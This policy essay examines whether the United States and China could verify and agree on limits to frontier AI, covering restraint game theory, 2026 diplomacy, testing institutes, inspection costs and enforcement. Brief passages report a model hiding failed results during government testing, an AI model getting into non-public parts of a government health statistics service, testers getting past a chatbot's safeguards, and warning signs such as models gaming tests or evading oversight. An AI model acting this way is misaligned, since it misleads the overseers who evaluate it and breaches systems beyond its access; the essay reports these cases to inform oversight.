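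But inspectors who collect thousands of narrow answers can still learn things such as how often a laboratory trains models. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, which is far from showing that a system could withstand a hostile state. A suspicious result would also put pressure on the operator to reveal more when trust was lowest. And a filter on declared sites wouldn't reassure a government about secret ones. So Daley's cycle looks avoidable in routine checks but hard to escape in disputes and in the search for hidden chips. Daley himself expects only to slow the cycle, not to break it completely.

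Some supporters of a slowdown would accept the loss of secrecy. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with access to code, staff messages and records of what the chips are doing. They could then check compliance with rules that chip sensors can't easily verify, such as limits on AI systems that do AI research. The commentary argues that the loss of secrecy would change little, because states can already steal much of what these companies know. Plan A, by Larsen and others, goes further and calls for AI research to be public.

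Whole-company inspection is probably the fastest way to verify detailed rules, since it needs no new technology. The obstacle is mostly willingness to allow it. Inspection could reveal more than spying does, which weakens the argument that secrets leak anyway. A spy may get part of a design and cannot be sure it is complete, while an inspector could read everything and ask its author to explain. The country with the lead would lose more from this than the one behind. Companies would also have to protect customers' data and separate any military work, so they would still need to filter what inspectors see.

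The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, makes the more basic objection that arms control, with its counts and caps, suits weapons but not AI, a general-purpose technology that countries compete over through chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good reason to doubt that a cap on chips would control everything that matters about AI. But it does not show that inspectors could not verify the cap, since they can count chips and factories.

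### What governments could verify today

The United States and China could verify declarations of very large training runs at known data centres if both admitted inspectors. Inspectors would count the chips, review records, question staff and compare chip numbers with factory sales. This would provide useful evidence but not proof, because the technical checks are still immature. Inspectors could be more certain about whether a country had switched off chips as an agreement required.

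Higher thresholds would be easier to verify. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would need about a month for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but about nine and a half months for 10<sup>26</sup>, which would give spies and whistleblowers more time to expose it. More efficient training would gradually reduce that advantage. A higher threshold also lets more dangerous models through, so it may protect people less than a lower one that is harder to verify.

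Daley thinks such checks could more realistically provide early warning of large training runs than enforce a cap on capability, because early warning would let both countries continue to develop AI. The warning would have to come during training, since inspectors could do little once the developer had finished and copied the model.

Governments cannot currently verify that nobody is training models on a few dozen chips or working on a forbidden idea. They would also struggle with rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, finds severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of AI in such devices. If an agreement required safety tests, secure hardware might eventually prove that the tested model was the one in use, but inspectors would still have no reliable way to test whether that model was safe.

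## Do the United States and China have reason to agree?

Better inspections help only if governments want an agreement to inspect. The United States and China would both gain from limiting AI together if neither expected to win a race and keep control of what it built. But each would also have to believe that the other shared this view. Their leaders met three times in 2026 and agreed to hold talks on AI risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but they set no limit on the models that their companies may train.

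### When restraint pays

Suppose each country must either restrain its AI developers or race. If both restrain them, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 1, because they take more risks and neither gets ahead. If only one races, the other scores 0. The score for racing alone, labeled *T* in the table, is disputed. Each cell gives the American score first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
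| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, *T* |
| US races | *T*, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *T* is 4, racing is always better. A country that races scores 4 instead of 3 if its rival shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and score 1, though each would score 3 if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither country can rely on the other's promise of restraint, because each does better by breaking its promise.

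If *T* is 2, the better choice depends on the other country. Racing still beats restraint against a rival that races, but restraint now wins, by 3 to 2, against a rival that shows restraint. This is a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. If *p* is a government's confidence that the other will comply, restraint pays on average when:

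$$3p > Tp + (1-p), \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{1}{4-T}$$

With *T* at 2, each side has to be more than 50% confident. The requirement rises quickly from there.

| Score for racing alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 67% |
| 2.9 | 91% |
| 3 or more | No level is enough |

Much of the dispute over feasibility is about how large *T* is. Even if two people agree on everything else about the United States and China, the one who estimates *T* at 4 will think talks about restraint are a waste of time, and the one who estimates it at 2 will think they are urgent.

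*T* depends partly on whether a lead would last. If AI systems take over most AI research, a lead of a few months might grow until the other country could never catch up. But a country that raced alone would gain only a short advantage if its rival could steal or copy its methods within a year. The falling cost of training doesn't strongly support either view, because followers can reproduce last year's best model cheaply, but by then the leader has a better one.

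*T* also depends on whether the winner would control what it built. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 to a country that keeps control and 0 to one that loses it. A government that puts the chance of keeping control at 50% should then value racing alone at 2, and racing stops being the automatic choice once that chance falls below 75%. The warning that Britain's AI Security Institute gave the prime minister about unreliable control is a good reason to put the chance low. (A joint race could also end in loss of control. Counting that would lower the score of 1 and make restraint look better still.)

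Governments also choose more than once. Even with *T* at 4, a country that cheats scores 4 once and then 1 in every later round, because the other side abandons the deal. A country that keeps its word continues to score 3. Keeping the deal therefore gives a higher expected total if the chance of another round is always above one in three and the other side notices cheating and responds. Rivals often cooperate without trust in this way. But this incentive disappears if the first country to cheat could win for good, because it would face no later rounds with lower scores.

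Verification changes the scores as well as each country's confidence in the other. Suppose *T* is 4, but each side has a 50% chance of catching a cheat early enough to race too, so that both end up with 1. Cheating while the other showed restraint would then score 2.5 on average, and showing restraint while the other cheated would score 0.5 instead of 0. Restraint becomes the better choice for a country that is more than 50% confident the other will also show restraint. So inspectors could miss half of all violations and still make an otherwise hopeless agreement workable, as long as they caught the other half in time.

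A deal depends on how each government sees the danger and on how it thinks the other sees it. If Beijing saw a stag hunt but believed that Washington saw a prisoner's dilemma, it should expect the United States to race, and so should race too. Leaders' public statements about the danger therefore affect the chance of a deal, even when they are not binding.

### The economic stake

Restraint would also cost money, and American companies have staked a great deal on continued growth. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The building boom has already left Alphabet and Meta spending more cash than they bring in, so they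 need the revenue that better models are supposed to produce.

In the example, lost revenue lowers the score for joint restraint. If that score fell from 3 to 2.5 while *T* stayed at 2, each side would need 67% confidence instead of 50%. If it fell to 2, no level of confidence would be enough. An industry that wants to prevent a deal therefore only has to convince the government that restraint is expensive, not that AI is safe.

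An agreement would destroy less than the full $3 trillion. That figure includes some items unrelated to AI, and most proposals would let data centres keep running existing models. A cap on new training runs would cost companies much less than an order to switch off chips. Still, the companies' builders, lenders and energy suppliers would lose business if growth stopped, so they would have reason to lobby against an agreement.

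By comparison, the two governments spent much of 2026 negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, a hundredth of that amount. In Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen says farm trade is easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and he thinks easy deals could build trust for harder ones.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

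The two governments had already tried an AI dialogue under President Biden. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI and Chinese officials complained about American export controls on AI chips. China sent mainly diplomats who handle relations with North America, not the officials who usually negotiate on AI.

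Trump and Xi held talks in Beijing on 14 May. Five days later, a Chinese spokesman announced that they had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The agenda seems to have been narrower than before. Fudan University, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes a focus on three specific risks, the first being AI that fails unexpectedly or escapes control.

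In the months before the summit, each country eased its controls on something the other needed. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that the United States relaxed some limits on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and that China suspended its export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American side presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. It also kept export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment out of the talks, though Beijing had pressed for changes to these controls more consistently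 than for anything else.

Xi then visited Washington, and the two leaders accepted the idea. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for incidents. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese call it the "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term.

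The summit produced no major breakthrough, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw value in the move from personal diplomacy to working-level contacts. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Wang thinks the two sides want more durable, institutional stability. They have reason to want it. In Shenzhen two months later, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but an assurance that depends on both leaders staying in power doesn't help a treaty meant to last after they leave.

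On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that Washington expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command. He said the dialogue would also help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but that the two countries' interests would not always align.

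A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). China's summary did not mention the testing and oversight that Bessent had described. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche compared the channel with Cold War crisis contacts and warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

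Slow incident reporting is a further difficulty. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. If such news takes about three months to reach an ally, a hotline to Beijing will be of little use until companies have to report incidents promptly to their own government.

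Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI should launch a major military operation by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that this had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why they could agree. Neither country expects to gain much by letting a machine start a war, so neither has much reason to cheat.

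The agreement also contains very little detail. More than a week later, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). China's own account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes.

It is unclear whether officials also held the separate dialogue session planned for November; two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a date for it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they may have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that ends on 10 January.

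The year's talks reached incident warnings, the third rung on the ladder of recommendations, and Bessent's plan to compare testing methods could lead to the fourth. That is not slow progress for six months. But the published agreements do not cover audits, compute limits or a halt.

### What each government says about rules

Trump has changed tone several times since September. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). At the summit later that month he was reluctant to add guardrails because they might make the United States lose its lead. On 4 October he set up an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

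In early November, Trump took a softer line, saying "I don't mind guardrails" provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Then in Shenzhen he told other leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

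Trump has therefore shifted somewhat on whether AI is dangerous, but hardly at all on the importance of staying ahead of China. His early November remark is consistent with a stag hunt, since guardrails that bound both countries equally would not leave the United States behind. The Shenzhen speech is consistent with a government that would refuse binding rules even if China accepted them. Treasury Secretary Bessent's view is closer to the one in the speech. After returning from Shenzhen, he said that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

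Xi has been more consistent. He called for shared rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, and in talks in Washington he insisted that AI must always remain under human control. According to the Chinese account of those talks, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), the two countries could also jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

These statements are weak evidence that China would accept limits. Beijing risks little by supporting global rules while Washington rejects them, and rules that slowed everyone down would suit China because it is behind. A Chinese offer that named a compute threshold or a number of inspections would be much stronger evidence.

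China is prepared to restrict AI when the restrictions fall mainly on foreigners. In October its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The ministries want to prevent AI from escaping control or spreading improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Under the draft, Chinese companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites and apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, according to an earlier AsiaOne report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

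The United States has done something similar with chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Both governments can evidently control frontier technology when they want to, and both have done so mainly to the other's disadvantage, which suggests that the obstacle is unwillingness more than inability.

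China wants chips, and the United States could offer them in return for inspections or limits on training. Bessent and his colleagues have ruled out this trade, partly because the chips would help China catch up. The offer may also be losing value. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because China is building its own supply. But he also thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If so, the United States still has time to use chips as leverage.

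### Is there a narrow opening?

On the pessimistic view, both governments are behaving as if racing alone were worth 4. The US government talks about risk but tightens chip controls in the same week, and neither government has offered to limit its own developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation could start with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even that. Some, such as the policy analyst Anton Leicht, doubt that a broad deal is possible before a crisis and would prepare for a narrow one afterward.

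Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI talks with China under Biden, recommends "targeted dialogue, maximum pressure" in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. The two can conflict. Pressure might make China more willing to bargain, but it also gives Beijing reason to think that Washington wants to win and would use any agreement to stay ahead. Pressure is more likely to help if the United States says what China could do to end it.

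Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose headline continues "Don't count them out either". Both parts proved right, since the summit produced a channel and a dialogue but no slowdown.

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, makes a more detailed case for hope. She formerly chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts that restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. She expects no agreement soon on privacy, censorship or military use. But she argues that neither government gains from AI that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone cause a biological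 disaster, and she would base a pact on that shared interest alone.

Wagman would have the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps in development must slow or stop when those signs appear, rather than negotiate a speed limit. The signs could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, sharp progress in dangerous biological or cyber skills, and unusual jumps in computing use. Because perfect verification is impossible, the aim would be to make detection likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that compliance is the rational choice.

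A pause that begins only if specific warning signs appear is a clever design because it improves the scores without requiring trust. It requires governments to give up less than a permanent cap would, and a government that doubts the danger can sign with little to lose because it expects the signs never to appear.

But the United States, as the leading country, will probably see the warning signs first. If only the developer that reaches them has to stop, China could catch up. Requiring both countries to stop together would keep China behind, and China would have to believe American reports about models it cannot inspect. The second version seems more feasible because the United States is harder to persuade, but China would probably want something in return.

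Timing also makes agreement difficult, because some of the signs that could trigger a pause may already have appeared. AI leads a fast-growing share of Anthropic's research, and GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results when Britain's institute tested it. Negotiators who chose a strict trigger today would therefore be agreeing to an immediate pause. A looser trigger would avoid that but might come too late.

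In 2023, a researcher tried to estimate how likely the US and China were to agree on training standards. The study's central idea is a "risk awareness moment", after which people are so worried about extreme AI risks that drastic measures become possible, though not inevitable. The researcher thought an agreement would need such a moment among policymakers, and probably the public, in at least one of the two countries. A worried government could then offer the other one incentives to join.

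If both countries had such moments of awareness and campaigners pushed hard, the researcher estimated a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would come to want the agreement. Serious negotiations with China would then have a 70% chance, which makes the overall chance about 40%. The researcher expected signature to take about four years from the moments of awareness, with a 90% range of two to eight. This estimate started from a weighted average of 4.5 years for past negotiations, which ranged from 2.9 years for multilateral agreements since 1945 to 9.4 for nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries. The researcher then shortened it slightly, expecting frightened governments to hurry.

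The researcher estimated the 40% by introspection, having found no good historical record of how often proposed agreements succeed. The 40% also depends on a condition that neither government clearly meets, so the unconditional chance is lower. The four-year estimate has a better basis. It implies that even if both governments became seriously alarmed this month, they would probably sign in late 2030, nearly two years into the next US president's term. Anyone who expects dangerous systems sooner should want governments to do the slow preparatory work, especially on verification, before they are frightened enough to sign.

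### What other countries can do without them

Other governments cannot limit frontier AI by themselves, because the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Those governments could write a treaty and invite both countries to join later, but the 2023 study describes this as unpromising. Nobody could compel the United States and China to sign, and if they wanted such a treaty, they could negotiate one directly with each other.

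Allies still matter to a bilateral deal, however. The same researcher expects China to refuse an agreement that leaves out countries such as Britain, which are close to the United States and could build advanced AI themselves. The researcher therefore favours having the United States and its allies agree informally on a common position, then negotiate a treaty with China, and gives this a 50% chance of being the easiest format, against 30% for a purely bilateral treaty. Britain or Japan could help by promising now to accept whatever limits the two powers accept, which would remove one Chinese objection and require little sacrifice.

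Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have more direct power, because the supply chain for AI chips depends on their companies. Together they could slow both the United States and China by withholding supplies. But they depend on the United States for protection and on both countries for trade, so they would be taking an enormous risk on behalf of everyone else. A cut-off also would not affect the roughly 20 million frontier chips that companies already own. These governments are more likely to use their position to support an agreement, by reporting chip production and sales to its inspectors.

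Countries that host rented computing power could require cloud companies to check who their customers are and what those customers train. But these countries have less leverage than they appear to, because the United States can decide which chips they receive, as its November restrictions show.

Other governments can also supply what the United States and China would find hard to build together. Both sides would have to trust the data centre where inspectors repeat samples of each side's work, so a neutral country could host it. Testing institutes in Britain, Japan or Singapore could draft a common definition of a serious AI incident and try it out among themselves. The United States and China could then adopt it for their own channel without either having to accept the other's text. Britain could organise some of this when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

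## Do governments have the staff, money and legal powers?

If the United States and China agreed on limits to AI tomorrow, no government or international body would be ready to enforce them. Britain has skilled testers but no legal power to demand access to a company's model. The EU has that power but few staff to use it. The United States has authority over most of the leading companies but gives its testing centre very little money. Governments could find the money fairly easily, but hiring staff and passing laws would take longer.

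### The public testing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises it another £120 million, which would raise its budget by about 60% if spread over three years. The staff are capable. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute has attracted top technical people for less than industry pay, but warn it not to overstretch them.

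The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has had a much worse year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre still has no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its findings. In June, Senator Budd asked two White House officials about reports that someone had ordered it to stop (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). More recently, officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will mute findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope it will bring the centre more money.

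The shortage of money looks like unwillingness to spend, because the sums are tiny for the US government. IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, to do everything assigned to it in the administration's own AI plan. To match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget, it would need $850 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) explains that the administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, while cutting laboratory funding at its parent agency by 14%. The $28 million would pay for roughly what IFP considers the minimum useful version of the centre, with basic tests and little capacity to work with other countries.

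Some members of Congress want the centre to have more money. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved his bill to establish the centre in law, which would make it harder for a later president to close it.

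The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that by August 2026 the two units that deal with compliance and the risks of the most advanced models had a total of 71 people and expected about 40 more posts in 2027. Those posts would bring the total to about 110. The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

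China spreads the work over several organisations, so it has no single budget or headcount to compare with these. Its regulators already require companies to register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public. The state therefore has people who examine models, though much of what they look for is forbidden political content.

### What it would take to inspect the large data centres

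All of these bodies mainly test models or supervise companies. An agreement on training runs would also need inspectors to visit data centres. The nearest equivalent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million of the agency's €442.1 million regular budget for 2026 to verification. The IAEA has a few hundred inspectors, and in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, so verification costs about €130,000 per site per year.

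Scaling that figure up to the 335 to 1,325 data centres that used more than 10 megawatts in 2023 gives a bill of €44 million to €175 million. But the IAEA visits an average site only two or three times a year, and AI inspectors would probably have to come more often, because a company can finish a large training run in weeks. A rough estimate for two stricter schemes rests on these assumptions:

- Under the first scheme, four inspectors visit each site four times a year for five days, and need the same time again to prepare and write up. That makes 160 working days per site, out of the 220 that one person works in a year.
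- Under the second, two inspectors are always on site, perhaps one from each side. To cover one post around the clock takes about five people.
- Every two inspectors need one colleague to analyse data, translate or manage.
- Each post costs $350,000 a year, IFP's figure for a senior American technical official with overheads.

| | Four visits a year | Inspectors always present |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 370 to 1,450 | 5,000 to 20,000 |
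| Yearly cost | $130 million to $510 million | $1.8 billion to $7 billion |

The number of sites is the least certain assumption. Companies have built many large data centres since 2023, but plenty of the older ones hold few AI chips and could be removed from the list. The pay figure is too high for guards and clerks. The estimate also leaves out monitoring equipment, small clusters and the search for hidden sites.

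Even the largest bill, $7 billion a year, is affordable. Governments could charge it to the companies that own frontier AI chips. They own about 20 million, so the charge would be about $350 per chip each year, a little over 1% of the price of an H100.

Finding the people would be harder. The cheapest version of the first scheme needs more than three times as many people as the British institute's technical staff of about 100, and the second scheme needs at least fifty times as many. Most inspectors would not have to be AI researchers, though, since governments could train ordinary engineers to count chips, check seals and watch cameras. Governments would need specialists to judge whether a company's records of a training run made sense, and private firms could supply some of them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite 12,500 jobs in Britain's AI assurance industry, which checks AI products for customers,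 and they want the national accreditation body to certify the firms. But few of those workers have inspected a data centre, and a firm that inspects its own clients has a reason to be lenient.

An inspectorate also needs its members to keep paying. IAEA members refused to raise its budget even in line with inflation, which cut €51 million from the plan for 2026 and 2027 while the number of sites to inspect kept growing. Some members also don't pay what they owe. *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), expresses concern that €124.2 million was outstanding, nearly a third of the contributions due for 2025. An AI inspectorate would depend heavily on the United States and China, so either could weaken it by paying late, without formally breaking the agreement. Funding it through a charge on chips, paid before delivery, would be safer than relying on yearly contributions.

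### What the United States needs to bind itself

A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so an AI treaty would need support from both parties.

The president could instead make an executive agreement, which doesn't need Senate approval. This is quicker, but the president can promise only what existing law allows, and the next president can withdraw. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016 and has since left, rejoined and left again.

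Senate approval would reassure a rival less than it might expect, because presidents have also left treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Trump withdrew from the one banning medium-range land-based missiles in 2019. A third route, in which Congress approves an agreement by passing an ordinary law, looks better for AI. This takes a majority in each house and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. A president could still abandon the agreement, but the law's duties on American companies would remain until Congress repealed them.

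An agreement that limits training would need such a law anyway, because a promise between governments doesn't by itself let anyone enter a private data centre. Inspectors would need powers to:

1. enter a site when the owner objects;
2. count chips and copy records of what they have been doing;
3. question staff, and protect those who report violations;
4. obtain the model itself for testing;
5. order the company to pause a run or switch off chips while they investigate.

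American law has a precedent for inspecting companies under a treaty. The statute that carries out the chemical weapons treaty lets officials seek a search warrant when a company turns inspectors away. It also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If Congress copied the president's right to refuse into an AI law, China would probably insist on the same right, and each government could then keep inspectors out of the sites that the other worried about most.

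Other parts of the ambitious proposals would face challenges in court. Companies might claim compensation for chips that the government made useless. A ban on publishing AI research, like the one in the MIRI draft, would conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, and judges might well strike it down. A president could take less contentious steps alone. The Biden administration used a Cold War law on industrial production to make companies report large training runs, and a later president could probably do the same.

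### What the other parties need

In Britain, ministers can ratify a treaty once it has been before Parliament for 21 sitting days without an objection. But the AI Security Institute sees new models only with the companies' permission, and Parliament would have to pass a law before officials could demand anything from a developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. A British law would not fully solve this, since the models and most of the staff who understand them are in the United States, but it would give the companies a legal reason to refuse such requests.

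The EU has gone furthest in writing these powers into law. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain the models for testing, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Fortune (2026) adds that investigators may interview staff. For AI systems under its direct supervision, the office can also inspect premises and take a product off the market.

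These powers don't cover military AI, which the AI Act leaves to national governments, and they don't give EU officials the right to enter data centres in countries such as the United States or China. They are also slow. When a national authority asks the AI Office to take up a case, the office has up to four months to reply whether it will, and a developer could finish a large training run in that time.

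China's leaders face the fewest legal obstacles. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and it does not defy the Communist Party's leadership. Regulators can already stop a company from operating. But Chinese law gives foreign inspectors no right to enter and report what they find without the government's approval, so an agreement would have to create one.

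### How the EU's rules came before its standards

The AI Act became law in August 2024 with a fixed timetable. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The rules for high-risk AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices will follow on 2 August 2028, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Act was originally supposed to apply in full a year earlier.

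The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons for the postponement in its preamble. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national systems for supervising companies and certifying products. The European Commission had warned of the same delays when it proposed the postponement in November 2025. Companies therefore faced legal duties without technical standards for meeting them, and in some countries they had no authority to ask. The problem has continued since the postponement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) notes that effective enforcement still depends on member states appointing authorities and giving them enough resources.

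The EU was unable to act on time, partly through its own fault, since governments could have appointed authorities earlier. Legislators also passed the delay as part of a campaign to simplify regulation and make European companies more competitive, so some of them may have welcomed the excuse.

The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose models, which include the frontier models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office's power to enforce them began on schedule. It helped that they cover few companies and have a single enforcer in Brussels, whereas the high-risk rules cover thousands of products and rely on authorities in 27 countries. An AI treaty limited to a few large developers would be closer to the general-purpose rules, which gives its supporters some encouragement. Still, the EU needed two years to prepare even these simpler rules, with courts, civil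 servants and a budget already in place, while the MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to register their chip clusters.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 two American companies gave outsiders more access than any government had obtained by law. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

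OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with four groups: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each group has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Embedding officials in AI companies is a cheap way for governments to learn what the companies are doing. Placing six officials at each of the dozen companies that had published safety frameworks by early 2025 would take 72 people and, at IFP's rate, cost about $25 million a year. That is less than the administration has requested for its testing centre in 2027. Embedded staff can also notice things that a visitor to a data centre would miss, such as a plan to hand more research over to AI systems.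 METR's staff already have the skills that governments find hard to hire.

METR has less power than bank examiners, however. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, because they work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. A company under financial pressure might agree to less next year. METR also works at both companies, so if it lost the trust of either, or made the same mistake at both, much of the outside scrutiny of American frontier AI would suffer at once. There is no reason to think that the Chinese government would accept assurances from an American nonprofit chosen by American companies.

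A law could fix the first problem by requiring every developer above a compute threshold to admit evaluators from an approved list, letting the government choose which ones, and forbidding the company to delay a report about a severe danger. Companies would still need to protect their trade secrets, and a neutral party would have to settle disputes over redactions. But the evaluators would then reduce the government's workload without leaving it dependent on the companies' consent.

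### Making states comply

Domestic law can deal with a company that breaks the rules. If a government breaks them or stays out of the agreement, the main tools other governments have are sanctions, controls on chips, and the disruption of forbidden projects. They would need at least one that works on third countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, they would probably have a couple of years before someone else caught up.

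Sanctions carry the least risk of war. The United States can use them most effectively, because most international banks need access to dollars and a president can impose sanctions without a new law. The EU can close a large market, but all 27 governments must agree. China can withhold minerals that other countries' factories depend on. The United Nations Security Council could order sanctions that bind every country, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. A small country that wanted to host a forbidden data centre would find it very hard to withstand American and Chinese sanctions together. Sanctions between the United States and China would hurt both countries. Sanctions also take months or years to work, which may be too late to stop a training run.

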